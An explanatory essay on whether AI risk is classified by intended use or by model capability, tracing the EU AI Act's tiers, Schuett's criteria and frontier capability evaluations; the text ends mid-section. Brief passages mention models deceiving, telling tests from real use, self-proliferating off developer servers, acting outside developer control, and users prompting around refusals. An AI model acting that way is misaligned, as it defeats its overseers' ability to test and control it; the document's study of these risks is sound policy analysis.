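# Classifying AI Risk by Use or by Capability

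## What it means to classify AI risk by use or by capability

Classifying AI risk means sorting AI systems, or the models inside them, into classes that carry different duties. Governments and AI developers do this in two main ways. Some assign a system a *use-case tier* based on its purpose or setting, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. Others assign a model a *capability category* based on what it can do, regardless of how it is used. The European Union's high-risk category, South Korea's high-impact category and the tiers in a Brazilian bill are all based on use. AI companies use capability categories in their safety policies, and EU law has also included them since 2024.

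Suppose a company offers the same large language model to two customers. One is an employer that uses it to read job applications and rank the candidates. The other is a firm where a chemist asks it about a reaction.

A regulator who classifies by use will treat the two customers differently. The EU AI Act's list of sensitive uses, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications", so the employer's tool is high-risk. None of the list's eight areas, which range from biometrics to the administration of justice, covers answering chemistry questions. A tester who classifies by capability asks whether the model could give someone real help towards, say, a chemical weapon. If it could, the model belongs in the dangerous category for both customers, even though the employer will never ask it about chemistry. Otherwise it stays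 out of that category, however likely the ranking tool is to turn away qualified disabled applicants.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) give nearly the same example in *Catastrophic Liability*. They write that a system that evaluates job candidates is high-risk under the EU Act, while the underlying model may pose wider risks during training, as it develops abilities that could be used to deceive or to get around safety measures.

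Classification by use can be very fine-grained, even among tasks that one language model could do. In the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that scores and shortlists candidates is high-risk. A tool that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt because this is a narrow procedural task, and a tool that helps a candidate improve her own CV is out of scope.

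### The parts of a classification

Any scheme for classifying AI risk has to specify what it classifies, what triggers a classification, when the classification takes effect and who then has duties. The argument over use and capability is mostly about the trigger, but the choice of trigger tends to shape the other three.

**What is classified.** An AI system is the complete tool that turns inputs into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. The employer's ranking tool is a system, and the language model is one component of it. Use-case tiers apply to systems, because a general-purpose model on its own has no single purpose, while capability categories usually apply to models. The EU has both. *Comparative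 Global AI Regulation* (2024) points out that the Act has a special risk category for the model itself, even before anyone integrates it into a system.

The line between model and system is less clear than these definitions suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so their abilities no longer come from one model. They imagine a developer that has both a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Together, the two could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone, and testing models one at a time could miss it. They propose regulating the company instead, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

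A use-case scheme normally classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider declares in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Under the EU Act, a system is high-risk if it is, or protects, a regulated product that needs a third-party safety assessment, or if its intended purpose is on the list of sensitive uses. Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

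General-purpose tools are hard to classify by this trigger because their makers advertise them for almost everything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the provider's sales material promotes the excluded use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed tools and warns that it may set a high bar. On that reading, the chemist's assistant could be high-risk, but only because its brochure also recommends it for recruitment.

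A capability scheme applies when a model reaches a *capability threshold*, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a predefined capability at which additional safety measures become necessary. The relevant quantity is often *uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) counts a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without the model. For example, a model that recites a textbook provides little uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

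Capabilities are hard to measure, so lawmakers often use a *compute threshold* as a stand-in. This is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The Act uses the term *systemic risk* for the large-scale risk specific to these capabilities. The standard for high-impact capabilities moves whenever the most advanced models improve. Other laws and companies define leading models differently. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists "dual-use foundation models", "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and "frontier models" as overlapping terms that are not synonyms.

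Neither use nor capability measures risk itself, which the EU Act defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Developers commonly choose capability as a proxy, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. The same paper acknowledges that risk also depends on other factors, including how many malicious actors there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well prepared society is. Critics who prefer to look at context can point to these factors. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* warns that a fixation on compute diverts attention from more meaningful signs of harm. But use is also a proxy. A list that includes recruitment does so because a recruitment system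 might treat applicants unfairly, though plenty of recruitment software may not.

A capability category can apply to a model earlier than a tier based on intended purpose. A model acquires its abilities in training, but there may be no customer or sales material to indicate its purpose during training or any later period of use inside the company that built it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this timing matters a great deal for deception and misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). If such properties emerge, they are likely to do so in training, and the eventual users will have little ability to detect them. A use-based rule can still cover some internal activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that deploys its own model to make money on the financial markets, where trading rules could apply.

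A capability scheme can start early, but it does not always do so. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A recital to the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also exempts a company from the ordinary model duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital treats models with systemic risk separately because of their "potential significantly negative effects".

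Capability categories place most duties on the model's developer, the party best able to test and change it, while use-case tiers spread duties along the supply chain. The EU AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A customer can take on the provider's duties by changing the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. This may apply to an employer that buys a general chatbot and turns it into a ranking tool. DLA Piper goes further, arguing that the user defines the intended purpose of tools such as ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act, which ties the purpose to what the provider intends, and with the Commission's draft, under which a provider's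 own marketing can make the system high-risk before any customer uses it.

### Schuett's three risk factors and six requirements

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett gave the distinction an early systematic treatment in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), which he later revised to cover the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. A law has to state what it applies to, and "AI" is too broad a term for this because it covers both game-playing programs and medical diagnosis. Schuett proposed that lawmakers instead name the sources of the risks they want to reduce. He divided these sources into technical approaches ("how it is made"), such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward signals; applications ("what it is used for"), such as facial recognition; and capabilities ("what it can do"), such as the ability to manipulate physical objects.

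He then drew up six requirements for a good legal definition, mostly from EU and US law. The rule against over-inclusiveness comes from proportionality, the principle that a law should not go further than its aim requires. The rule against under-inclusiveness comes from the need for laws to be effective. Precision and understandability come from the European principle of legal certainty and the American doctrine that a vague statute violates due process. Practicability and flexibility come from good legislative practice. The table gives his scores for applications and capabilities.

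| Requirement | What it demands | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | Met | Not met |
| Not under-inclusive | Takes in the cases that do need it | Not met | Not met |
| Precise | Gives a clear answer for any particular case | Met | Met |
| Understandable | Lets non-experts apply it, at least in principle | Met | Met |
| Practicable | Takes little effort and only information that people usually have | Met | Met |
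| Flexible | Accommodates technical progress | Debatable | Met |

The two columns differ in only two rows. Applications do better on over-inclusiveness because lawmakers are often worried about one particular application, whereas harmless machines can have the same capability as the ones that worry them. An industrial robot and a vending machine, for example, can both move objects. Capabilities do better on flexibility because new applications will almost certainly appear, and a list of old ones will not include them. Both fail on under-inclusiveness because neither accounts for all the relevant risk. Technical approaches do worse than either. They fail both tests of inclusiveness, and Schuett rated their flexibility unknown because nobody could tell whether developers would still use the same techniques in future.

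Schuett called the scoring "necessarily subjective", and some of the marks depend heavily on his examples. The marks for over-inclusiveness are one case, because an application is a narrow category only if the drafters word it narrowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that has a material effect on access to employment, banking and other services. They argue that, read literally, the bill could have covered a small business that posts a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the post.

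The marks for capabilities call for even more caution. Schuett's examples were the ability to interact physically with the world, to make decisions without a human, and to make decisions with legal effect. A system either has such an ability or lacks it, and an official can usually find out which. How much a system helps someone build a biological weapon is a matter of degree, and it varies with that person's skill. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the nature of the most worrying model properties "murky and contested". So the high marks for precision and practicability do not apply to the capabilities that matter most for catastrophe. Even a flexible definition needs some upkeep. The Center for Data Innovation wants frontier models defined by capabilities relevant to the risks, and it also wants a process for updating that definition regularly.

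Schuett advised combining elements. He gave the example of a regulation for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", which joins an application to a technical approach (supervised learning trains a system on labelled examples). Each added condition makes the scope more precise by excluding additional harmless systems. He suggested that the Commission, whose 2021 proposal combined a list of techniques with a list of high-risk applications, consider defining capabilities too. He did not dwell on the drawback that, if a system must satisfy every condition before the law applies, each new condition also excludes some dangerous systems. This would worsen under-inclusiveness, a test that every category had already failed.

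Lawmakers can avoid that drawback by running two schemes side by side, so that either use or capability can trigger regulation, as the EU eventually did. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, describes a law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can fall under both schemes. The European Commission explains that the agent may be a high-risk system because of its use, while its underlying model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating the model as a systemic risk.

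Schuett also asked whether his method would work for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He thought it plausible, "though the focus might shift from technical approaches to capabilities". He considered specific applications a less fruitful basis for such rules, because these systems are distinguished by their generality. But he doubted that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute, and suggested that lawmakers target narrower abilities that might lead to it, such as an agent's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance.

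### Six test cases

The choice between use and capability matters most for catastrophic risk, meaning mass death, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control. Following earlier work, Schuett divided AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Structural risks arise from how AI changes its surroundings rather than from a single culprit or faulty machine. Six cases cover these three types of risk.

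1. An AI model helps a small group make a pathogen.
2. AI carries out a major cyberattack.
3. A developer's own agents act outside its control in training or internal use.
4. An AI component of a power grid fails.
5. Armed forces use AI in weapons or nuclear command.
6. Harm builds up across millions of ordinary uses.

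## How Europe sorted AI by intended use, 2018 to mid-2023

Europe's use-case tiers have a German forerunner. In July 2018 the German government set up the Data Ethics Commission, with members from science, politics, industry, and privacy and consumer advocacy, according to BfDI, the federal data protection authority. Fifteen months later, the commission recommended that lawmakers sort all algorithmic systems, not just AI, by "criticality", meaning a system's potential for harm, judged by how likely and how severe the harm would be (Data Ethics Commission, 2019). It drew five levels of criticality as a pyramid.

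| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | Nothing beyond the quality rules for all products |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, checks after release |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Possible licensing before use |
| 4 | Serious | Wider disclosure, possibly a live interface for constant official oversight |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

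The German group wanted lawmakers to write a single set of criteria and apply it to every system, rather than assign levels from a list of uses. Severity would depend on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the total damage, and the group noted that harm to society might go well beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. Likelihood would depend on factors such as the software's role in a decision and whether anyone could reverse the effects. The same program might also rank higher if its operator was a state agency or a company with great market power. These criteria cover nearly everything that bears on risk, but a company could not simply look up its system's level. Someone would have to score each system, and two assessors might well disagree.

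The European Commission was moving in a similar direction. In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, Gil Gasiola traces the Commission's language from an "appropriate legal framework" in 2018 to an "impact-based approach" in 2019 and a risk-based one in 2020. He thinks the German pyramid may have inspired the Commission. The Commission never said so directly, but its 2021 impact assessment mentions the five levels, and a study it commissioned reproduces the whole pyramid.

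The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020) replaced open-ended scoring with a two-part test. An application would be high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and if its particular use in that sector was also likely to create significant risks. The second condition was meant to exclude harmless software within those sectors. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment scheduling system, whose faults would not normally justify legislation. It also proposed treating a few uses as high-risk in any sector, including remote biometric identification and recruitment, which would cover tools that rank CVs.

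The think tank cep approved of confining mandatory rules to high-risk applications but found the definition too imprecise for legal certainty, because the Commission had not explained when a risk was "significant". The Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, largely met this objection by dropping the two conditions and naming the uses instead. It banned four practices and set detailed requirements for two groups of high-risk systems, those in regulated products and those on a list of sensitive uses. It imposed transparency duties for some other systems and added no duties for the rest.

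### Why the Commission chose use

One reason was proportionality. The Act defines AI very broadly, so, as Gil Gasiola explains, it has to rely heavily on its risk levels to limit its reach. In its impact assessment, the Commission argued that mandatory requirements for everything that met the definition would be disproportionate. In the proposal's explanatory memorandum, it promised an approach "limited to the minimum necessary requirements", a phrase quoted in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023).

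The Commission also sorted AI by intended use because many of the harms that concerned it depend on context. The White Paper describes risks to fundamental rights in those terms, including in its discussion of face recognition. Software at an automated border gate compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph, and much the same technique can identify a stranger in a crowd from a database of thousands of people. The White Paper concludes that the effects on rights vary with "the purpose, context and scope of the use". This is a good argument for classifying by use when the concern is surveillance or discrimination, because the organisation that deploys a system usually decides what it is for. The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon is choosing a use that no provider will have declared.

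The Commission also had a ready-made legal model in product safety law. A manufacturer of lifts or medical devices in the EU declares what its product is for and shows that it meets the safety requirements before selling it. The White Paper proposed using these checks, called conformity assessments, for AI as well, and officials and companies already knew how they worked.

The White Paper acknowledged that product safety law was an imperfect fit for AI. The law focuses on risks present when a product goes on sale, whereas software can acquire new ones through updates or further learning. The Commission nevertheless assumed that an AI product's behaviour was "largely defined and constrained by its developers", and that people set its goals. That was a reasonable description of most commercial AI in early 2020.

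### The test in the Act, step by step

The EU institutions signed the final Act on 13 June 2024 and published it on 12 July, according to European Sources Online (2024). They had changed a great deal since 2021 but kept the test's basic sequence. In the earlier example of the employer's CV-ranking tool, a software company sells the tool under its own name and advertises it for shortlisting applicants. The company is therefore the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the intended purpose is recruitment.

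The first step is to check whether Article 5 prohibits the tool. In the text adopted by the Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2024), this article bans eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated detrimental treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
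- building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or political opinions
- live remote biometric identification by the police in public places

Several of the bans have exceptions. Emotion inference remains lawful for medical or safety reasons. The police may use live biometric identification to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Gil Gasiola distinguishes exceptions that balance competing interests from those for cases without the excessive risk. The police exceptions seem to balance interests, since the intrusion on passers-by is just as great when the police are looking for a kidnapped child.

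A tool that only reads and ranks CVs does none of the eight things Article 5 bans. If the company added a module that inferred nervousness from applicants' faces in video interviews, the ban on emotion inference would probably apply, and documentation or human oversight would not make the module lawful. Only the full legislative procedure can add a practice to the Article 5 list or remove one, as Gil Gasiola points out. The EU used that procedure in 2026 to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

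Article 6(1) sets out the product route. The European Commission explains that a system must meet two conditions to be high-risk under this route. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be intended as a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale. As adopted, Annex I contained 20 laws. Twelve cover goods such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, and eight cover transport, including cars, trains and aircraft. AI in the transport group can be high-risk, but most of the Act's requirements do not apply to it directly, so the EU has to introduce them through the sector's own rules.

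This route does not apply to the CV-ranking tool, because the tool is not a lift or a medical device and no such product depends on it for safety. It would apply to software that stops an industrial press when it detects a worker's hand, if the press needs a third-party assessment. That condition relies on what product regulators have already decided about which products need outside assessment. If the law lets a manufacturer certify a product without a third party, the AI inside it is not high-risk by this route, however sophisticated it is.

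The tool falls under Article 6(2), the listed-use route. Annex III lists about two dozen uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry on filtering job applications matches the tool's purpose almost word for word. The result is the same whether the tool runs on a simple scoring formula learned from past hires or on the most powerful language model, as long as the tool meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

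The company might then try the exemption in Article 6(3). The 2021 proposal had no such exemption, so everything on the list was high-risk. During the negotiations the Council wanted to release systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, while Parliament wanted to keep only those that posed a significant risk. The adopted version, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, releases a listed system that does not pose "a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence decisions. At least one of four conditions must hold:

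- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something that a person has already done
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it prepares for an assessment in one of the listed areas

The exemption does not cover the tool, even if the company argues that its ranking only prepares for the recruiter's own assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of the four conditions it meets. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance to predict her performance at work. Ranking applicants by their likely suitability for a job fits this definition.

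A provider decides for itself whether its listed system is exempt. Under the Act as adopted, a provider that considers its system exempt must document its reasoning before the sale, enter the system in an EU register and show the documentation to the authorities on request. Gil Gasiola describes this as a combination of two kinds of risk assessment, in which the legislator assesses a whole type of use in the abstract and the provider then assesses its own specific product. In theory this corrects a list that is too broad, but he warns that it also makes the scheme more complex and harder for regulators to scrutinise. The provider also has an interest in finding that its product is harmless.

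The CV-ranking tool is therefore high-risk, and its provider must manage the risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. Before selling the tool, the provider must also assess whether it meets these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside body. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*.

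A system's class can also change if the list does. Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify a use by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, whether it has already caused harm, whether the people affected can opt out and how reversible the outcome is. Several of these resemble the German group's criteria. In the Act, though, officials use them to revise the list, and companies do not have to score their own systems against them.

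The Commission can remove a use from the list if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It could remove recruitment tools on those grounds. It could also add a new method of managing workers, but not the chemist's assistant, which falls outside all eight areas. The Act requires the Commission to review the list every year, but Parliament and the Council must both adopt any proposal for a new area.

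### The case against the lists

Many legal scholars and campaigners thought the lists were too short. Gil Gasiola collects their objections, including responses to the 2021 proposal from the European consumer organisation BEUC and from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and her colleagues. The critics argued that the criteria for banned and high-risk systems were too narrow to cover every case in which AI could threaten fundamental rights. Smuha and her colleagues also criticised relying on lists instead of general prohibitions or objective criteria. A system that nobody had thought to list would face almost no requirements under the Act, and national governments could not fill the gap if the Act prevented them from adding their own rules.

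The critics also pointed out that the proposal gave people no way to complain about a system that had harmed them. The adopted Act partly addresses this. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and for most kinds of listed system, people significantly affected by a decision based on the system can ask for an explanation of the decision. An applicant rejected because of the tool's ranking could do both once the rules apply.

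In a related criticism from 2021, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius described an "unusual misalignment" between the proposal's scope, which covered all AI systems, and its substantive duties, most of which applied only to high-risk ones. Gil Gasiola replies that this is part of the approach, because it keeps the law's burdens proportionate. His reply explains the design but doesn't show that the right systems are on the high-risk list, which was the critics' main complaint.

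Gil Gasiola criticizes the Commission's pyramid diagram, whose four levels are unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. He argues that "limited risk" is not really a level, because its transparency duties apply alongside the classification. If the CV-ranking tool also questioned applicants through a chatbot, it would be high-risk and its provider would still have to make sure applicants knew they were dealing with a machine. The diagram also has no place for systems that are on the list but exempt, although their providers have duties that do not apply to ordinary software. He proposes replacing the pyramid with a decision diagram of yes-or-no questions, which would make the existing test easier to follow without changing which systems it covers.

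Critics on the other side objected that the requirements for high-risk systems were unrealistic. The proposal required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argued in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that these criteria contradict basic statistical ideas in machine learning. Checking that a dataset is free of errors requires a good knowledge of the truth it is supposed to record, and a dataset that was complete last year may not be complete today. They feared that demanding perfect data would discourage investment. They also doubted that human overseers could help much, because AI systems produce too many results for people to check each one and rare errors seldom show up in a sample.

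Fraser and Bello y Villarino made a similar complaint about the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from EU medical device law. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard because it let device manufacturers consider costs. The standards body later clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk regardless of cost. The organisations that certify devices then reported that they were unsure when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants told their clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's draft, which added a reasonableness standard and a comparison of costs and benefits.

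Lawmakers softened both requirements. In the adopted text, data must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", and providers must reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible". The first change removes the demand for perfect data, but the wording on risk still does not mention cost.

### Military, national security and research uses

Some systems are exempt from the test. The White Paper did not cover military AI, as European Sources Online's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes, and the 2021 proposal excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The adopted Act has a broader exclusion. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This applies to any kind of organisation, including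 private contractors. The same paragraph preserves the member states' powers over national security. It also excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A system that selects targets and has no other purpose is outside the Act. But if the software company sells its CV-ranking tool to both civilian employers and an army, it has the provider's usual duties, because the tool also has a civilian purpose. Under a recital to the Act, the army may still use such a tool for military purposes without coming under the law. If an army lends a military system to the police or to a civilian relief operation, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

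Article 2 has two exclusions for research. Paragraph 6 exempts systems and models, including their output, "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of ...". Paragraph 8 is broader and exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. Other EU law still applies to these activities, and paragraph 8 expressly does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

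The software company can therefore train its tool and test it on old applications without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exclusion does not cover tests on people applying for real vacancies, which require, among other things, official approval of a testing plan and the applicants' informed consent. An employer that builds a ranking tool and uses it for its own hiring must also meet the high-risk requirements, because the Act defines "putting into service" to include a provider's own use of a system for its intended purpose.

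The research exclusion makes sense for the harms that product law normally deals with, because they arise when a product is used. A CV-ranking tool, for example, cannot treat an applicant unfairly until someone uses it on her. But an AI agent with internet access can cause damage outside the laboratory while its developer is still training it, before the use-based test applies.

### General-purpose models, 2021 to June 2023

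The April 2021 proposal assumed that a provider would know what its system was for, and it had no rules specific to general-purpose AI. Yet a year earlier OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that other companies could build into whatever products they chose.

Suppose the company behind the CV-ranking tool had built it on a model like GPT-3. Under the proposal, this company would have been the provider, because it chose the purpose and put its name on the product, and it would have had to ensure the quality of the training data and the accuracy of the results. The model's developer held most of the data and had done most of the training, but it would have had no high-risk duties because it had not declared a purpose on the list. Responsibility would have fallen on the company that was less able to examine the model or correct its faults.

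The member states first chose to keep this arrangement. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's negotiations, circulated a compromise text with an article on general-purpose systems. Placing such a system on the market would not by itself bring it under the regulation, but anyone who gave it a regulated purpose would count as its provider. The text therefore classified these systems entirely by use and placed the whole regulatory burden on those who put them to regulated uses.

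In 2022, under French and then Czech chairmanship, the Council changed its approach. Its negotiating position, adopted on 6 December, defined a general-purpose AI system as one whose provider intends it to perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating. According to Kretschmer and colleagues, if such a system "may" be used as high-risk AI or as a component of it, its provider must meet the requirements for high-risk systems. This applies even if the provider supplies only a pre-trained model that the customer will train further. The Commission would have the power to adapt the requirements to general-purpose AI.

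A provider could avoid these duties by explicitly and in good faith excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless it had reason to believe that people might misuse the system.

Both halves of this rule were hard to apply. Almost any capable language model may be used to rank CVs, mark exams or assess an asylum claim, so the word "may" brought in nearly every provider. A sentence in the instructions could then exempt nearly all of them, unless the authorities read the good-faith condition strictly. On a strict reading, the provider of a popular chatbot could hardly claim to have no reason to expect misuse, so the companies most likely to want the exemption would be unable to use it. The outcome would depend on how regulators interpreted two or three phrases, and very little on how dangerous a particular model was.

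Developers had been arguing for a rule based on use. In June 2023 *TIME* published a paper that OpenAI had given to EU officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though it acknowledged that customers could use the model's capabilities for high-risk purposes. On this view, the law should regulate, for example, a recruitment tool that a customer built on GPT-3, but not GPT-3 itself.

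Some independent scholars reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, argued that the Council's rule would require developers to assess and manage risks for an enormous range of hypothetical applications, most of which would never exist. They expected this to be prohibitively difficult, especially for smaller developers. They wanted high-risk duties to apply to concrete high-risk applications, with some minimum standards for all large generative models. To address the objection that downstream companies lack information, they proposed requiring the parties along the supply chain to cooperate.

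Campaigners and critical researchers rejected the idea that a model is neutral until somebody chooses a use for it. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, published a policy brief with more than 50 signatories. The signatories argued that general-purpose models carry risks of their own, some of which come from decisions about training data that a customer cannot undo, so regulation should cover development as well as the final application. They also opposed the Council's exemption, arguing that developers should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

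Hacker, Engel and Mauer were persuasive about the Council's text, under which developers would have had to apply requirements written for a specific purpose to products that had none. But the campaigners were more persuasive about information. If a flaw arises in the training data, placing a duty on the company that sells the recruitment tool cannot remove it. A cooperation duty helps that company learn about the flaw, but the developer would still have to retrain the model.

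Kretschmer and colleagues objected to the whole framework. Product safety law starts with a particular harm and works backwards to the measures that would prevent it. They thought this approach unsuitable for AI, which is so versatile that it can cause a vast range of harms. They wanted legislators to concentrate on inputs, especially data, and to rely on liability after harm occurs. Developers and deployers would share that liability according to the source of the harm and how often the system was in use. The prospect of paying damages would give companies a reason to know their data and to retrain a system that broke the law. Such liability can compensate a rejected job applicant, but it is a much weaker remedy for a catastrophe, which could bankrupt the company responsible or leave nobody to sue.

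OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position, and the chatbot's success shaped the debate in Parliament. On 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, Parliament adopted a position that would regulate certain models in their own right. It defined a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. Before releasing such a model, its developer would have to identify and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks and document those it could not mitigate. It would also have to control the quality of its data, write documentation for companies that built on the model and register the model with the EU. These duties did not depend on intended use, so a developer could not avoid them by ruling out certain uses in its instructions.

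Parliament's category depended on how broadly a developer had trained a model and how many tasks people could adapt it to, not on whether the model had dangerous capabilities. The developer of a modest open-source language model would therefore have had the same basic duties as the developer of the most powerful commercial one. Others were already proposing to draw a line by capability. An open letter in March 2023, which Kretschmer and colleagues cite, had called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. When Parliament and the Council later reconciled their texts, they wrote a separate chapter on general-purpose models that uses both generality and capability.

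## How dangerous capabilities became a basis for classification, 2023 to 2024

The open letter of March 2023 used the overall power of GPT-4 as its threshold. Over the next four months, two papers proposed looking instead for specific abilities that could lead to a catastrophe. The first, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), came from researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. It argued that developers should test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and use the results to help decide whether to train a model further, whether to release it and how closely to guard it.

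Shevlane and his colleagues were responding in part to the draft EU AI Act's list of high-risk applications. They wrote that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities "could pose risks even in seemingly low-risk domains". They wanted to keep classification by use, but thought regulators also needed to assess the model itself and that the tools for doing so were missing.

Their paper lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (for example, telling a test from real use) and self-proliferation (escaping from the developer's computers and running elsewhere). They focused on extreme harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or a war between states. They left out harm from models that do important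 tasks badly. They also left out structural risks, because those depend so much on factors outside the model.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) separated what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model might be able to deceive people yet reliably refrain from it, so developers would need "alignment evaluations" of its behaviour as well as tests of its abilities. But the paper proposed classifying models by ability alone. Under its rule, a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned. The developer would then need strong evidence of good behaviour and strong controls on misuse before releasing the model.

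### Three reasons to regulate the model

The second paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, had 24 authors, including Markus Anderljung and several others who had worked on the first. It gives three reasons why rules for particular sectors would miss some of the most severe risks.

Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. As developers trained larger language models, some abilities improved abruptly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Others were discovered only after release. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it solved problems much better when prompted to reason step by step. Anderljung and his co-authors acknowledged that other researchers dispute how sudden these improvements are. The case for testing holds either way, because even an ability that improves gradually can go unnoticed for a year.

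Misuse is hard to stop after release. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Many harmful requests also look the same as harmless ones. A company that wants advertising copy and a propagandist who wants persuasive posts may type nearly identical instructions.

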